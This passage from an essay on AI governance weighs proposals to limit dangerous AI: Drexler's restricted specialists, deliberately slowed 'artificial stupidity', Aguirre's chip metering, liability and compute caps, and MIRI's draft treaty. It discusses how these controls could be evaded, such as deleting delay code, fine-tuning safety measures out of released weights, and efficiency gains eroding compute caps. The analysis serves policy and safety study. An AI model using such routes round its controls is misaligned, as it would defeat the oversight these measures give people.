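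One reply is to restrict what passes between the parts. Drexler's specialists would accept and return only technical descriptions, so a loop around the antibiotic designer could produce more antibiotics but couldn't plan a fraud. Aguirre also allows systems made of many parts, as long as no part comes close to AGI and people can monitor and control the whole. These replies are fairly convincing inside a single well-run laboratory but weaker outside it, because anyone can connect a specialist to a capable open model such as Kimi K3, which supplies the general knowledge the specialist lacks.

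Artificial stupidity has a related gap, because the limits Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose apply to one machine, and a company could still run a million copies of it. They do mention that many lesser minds could together form a superintelligence.

### Taking the limits off

A delay before each decision may be only a few lines of code, which whoever runs the machine can delete. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest encrypting the code and forbidding the machine to rewrite it. They argue that the machine couldn't talk people into changing the code, because it would be no more intelligent than they are. But people of ordinary intelligence often persuade each other, and an owner who could earn more with a faster machine might remove the delay without any persuasion.

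Restoring missing knowledge is harder than deleting a delay, because it requires further training. That training may still be easy for anyone who has the weights. Aguirre notes that when companies release models that anyone can modify, users can probably remove the built-in safety measures, so he wants strong restrictions on what companies may release.

Aguirre would also build some of the limits into the chips. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human* describes processors that perform only a licensed amount of computation and then stop until they receive a new signed permission. A chip could also refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Users couldn't get around these controls just by changing the AI software. Phones already use similar security features to block unapproved operating systems. However, metering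 limits how much computation people use, not what they use it for, so the same limit would apply to a system that designs antibiotics and to an agent. Aguirre suggests that chips could also produce proof of which code and data went into a training run, which would give inspectors more information.

### Losing to unrestricted systems

Mateusz lists incentives among the main problems with AI that only advises people. An agent that acts by itself is more useful in many fields, so its owners will want to bend the rules or stretch the definition of a tool. If the Scientist AI takes a minute to suggest an experiment and a chemist takes a day to approve it, a rival whose agent controls a robotic laboratory will run far more experiments.

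A narrow system can still be the best at its task. Mateusz gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has brought large benefits to biology and poses no threat of taking over the world. Aguirre expects companies that can't build ever larger models to put their money into better and more specialised ones. This seems plausible for predicting protein shapes but much less so for running a company, where customers would pay for generality and autonomy.

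Mateusz hopes that a safe and profitable alternative would weaken the race to build AGI. A commenter replied that convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others would soon be able to build powerful unrestricted systems. Voluntary limits will probably fail where developers would give up the most by following them, so these proposals need some form of enforcement.

### Liability and limits on computation

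Aguirre's quickest measure is strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. The developer would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had made no mistake, as keepers of wild animals already must. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer who proved that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only ordinary liability. The maker of the antibiotic designer could probably prove that it was narrow.

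Courts mostly act after harm has been done, and Aguirre agrees that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale disasters. He would add licences and caps on computation. For the most capable systems, the licences would require guarantees of safety before development. The total computation that goes into any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used to train a model when he wrote. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 processors.

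A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sets a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

Both caps loosen over time unless governments keep lowering them. If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, a cap of C operations allows as much after t years as a larger cap would allow today:

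effective cap = C · gᵗ

With g = 3, the cap permits 3³ = 27 times as much effective computation after three years. A design 1,000 times as efficient would raise the permitted amount much further, and all at once.

| When the run takes place | Effective size of Aguirre's cap | Effective size of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| After 1 year | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| After 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
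| After 6 years | 7.3 × 10²⁹ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Today, with a design 1,000 times as efficient | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |

With the better design, MIRI's strict cap would immediately become as loose as Aguirre's is now. Ordinary progress would also weaken it fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could match that model within the cap about fifteen months after its release.

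Aguirre acknowledges the problem. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and says a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Governments could lower the cap threefold every year, but it would then cover smaller and smaller clusters. They would also have to know about each gain in efficiency, and a company that found a much better design might keep it secret.

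The table may overstate how quickly a low cap loses its effect. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation, so a cap that keeps training runs small would also reduce the benefit of any discovery that works best at large scale. The cap could also slow such discoveries, because researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. Neither effect would do much to limit a design that works well on a few processors.

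### Byrnes's case against relying on regulation

Byrnes expects such a design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would then help governments only slightly.

He thinks the discovery would be no easier to stop. He expects it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results freely, and he considers government regulation of this work too unlikely to be worth discussing. As a warning, he recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

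Byrnes also thinks campaigns against language models may help the researchers trying to replace them. These researchers can agree with the campaigners that language models are dangerous, then present their own approach as safer. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of in this line of research already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes they are mostly sincere, which would make them more convincing to colleagues and regulators.

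This is a plausible risk, but his evidence is a handful of examples. He doesn't show that any campaign has moved money or researchers towards new paradigms. He also anticipates the campaigners' reply that people warned about AI in general for decades and hardly anyone listened until there were language models to point to. He has no real answer to this, and still thinks it is worthwhile to educate the public about the wider risk.

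### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues agree that limits on computation aren't enough, and would also restrict research. Under their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing models, and the agreement would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Drexler's antibiotic designer would probably qualify too, if its makers could train it without the forbidden research.

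The research ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues justify it partly with the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a single H100 two and a half years from now could do what 16 can do today, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They also point to sudden gains, such as the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain, which would give governments less warning than steady progress.

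To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. That may be right for language models, but a method based on the brain could come from people nobody had thought to monitor.

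Under the agreement, a training run of 2 × 10²² operations, Byrnes's forecast for a human-level system, would legally need approval. But 16 H100s could finish it in about two weeks outside any monitored facility. The hardware limits wouldn't physically prevent the run, so stopping it would depend entirely on the research ban. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust if other paradigms succeeded with much less computation.

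They would also ban other paradigms that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right, a new paradigm will look unimportant until at most two years before it produces a superintelligence, so governments could easily act too late. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will need very large clusters, inspectors would have a good chance of finding them, and the agreement would work much better.

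The agreement would have drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues expect it to last for decades if necessary. They accept that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, harm the industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than they expect from the current race. They say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.
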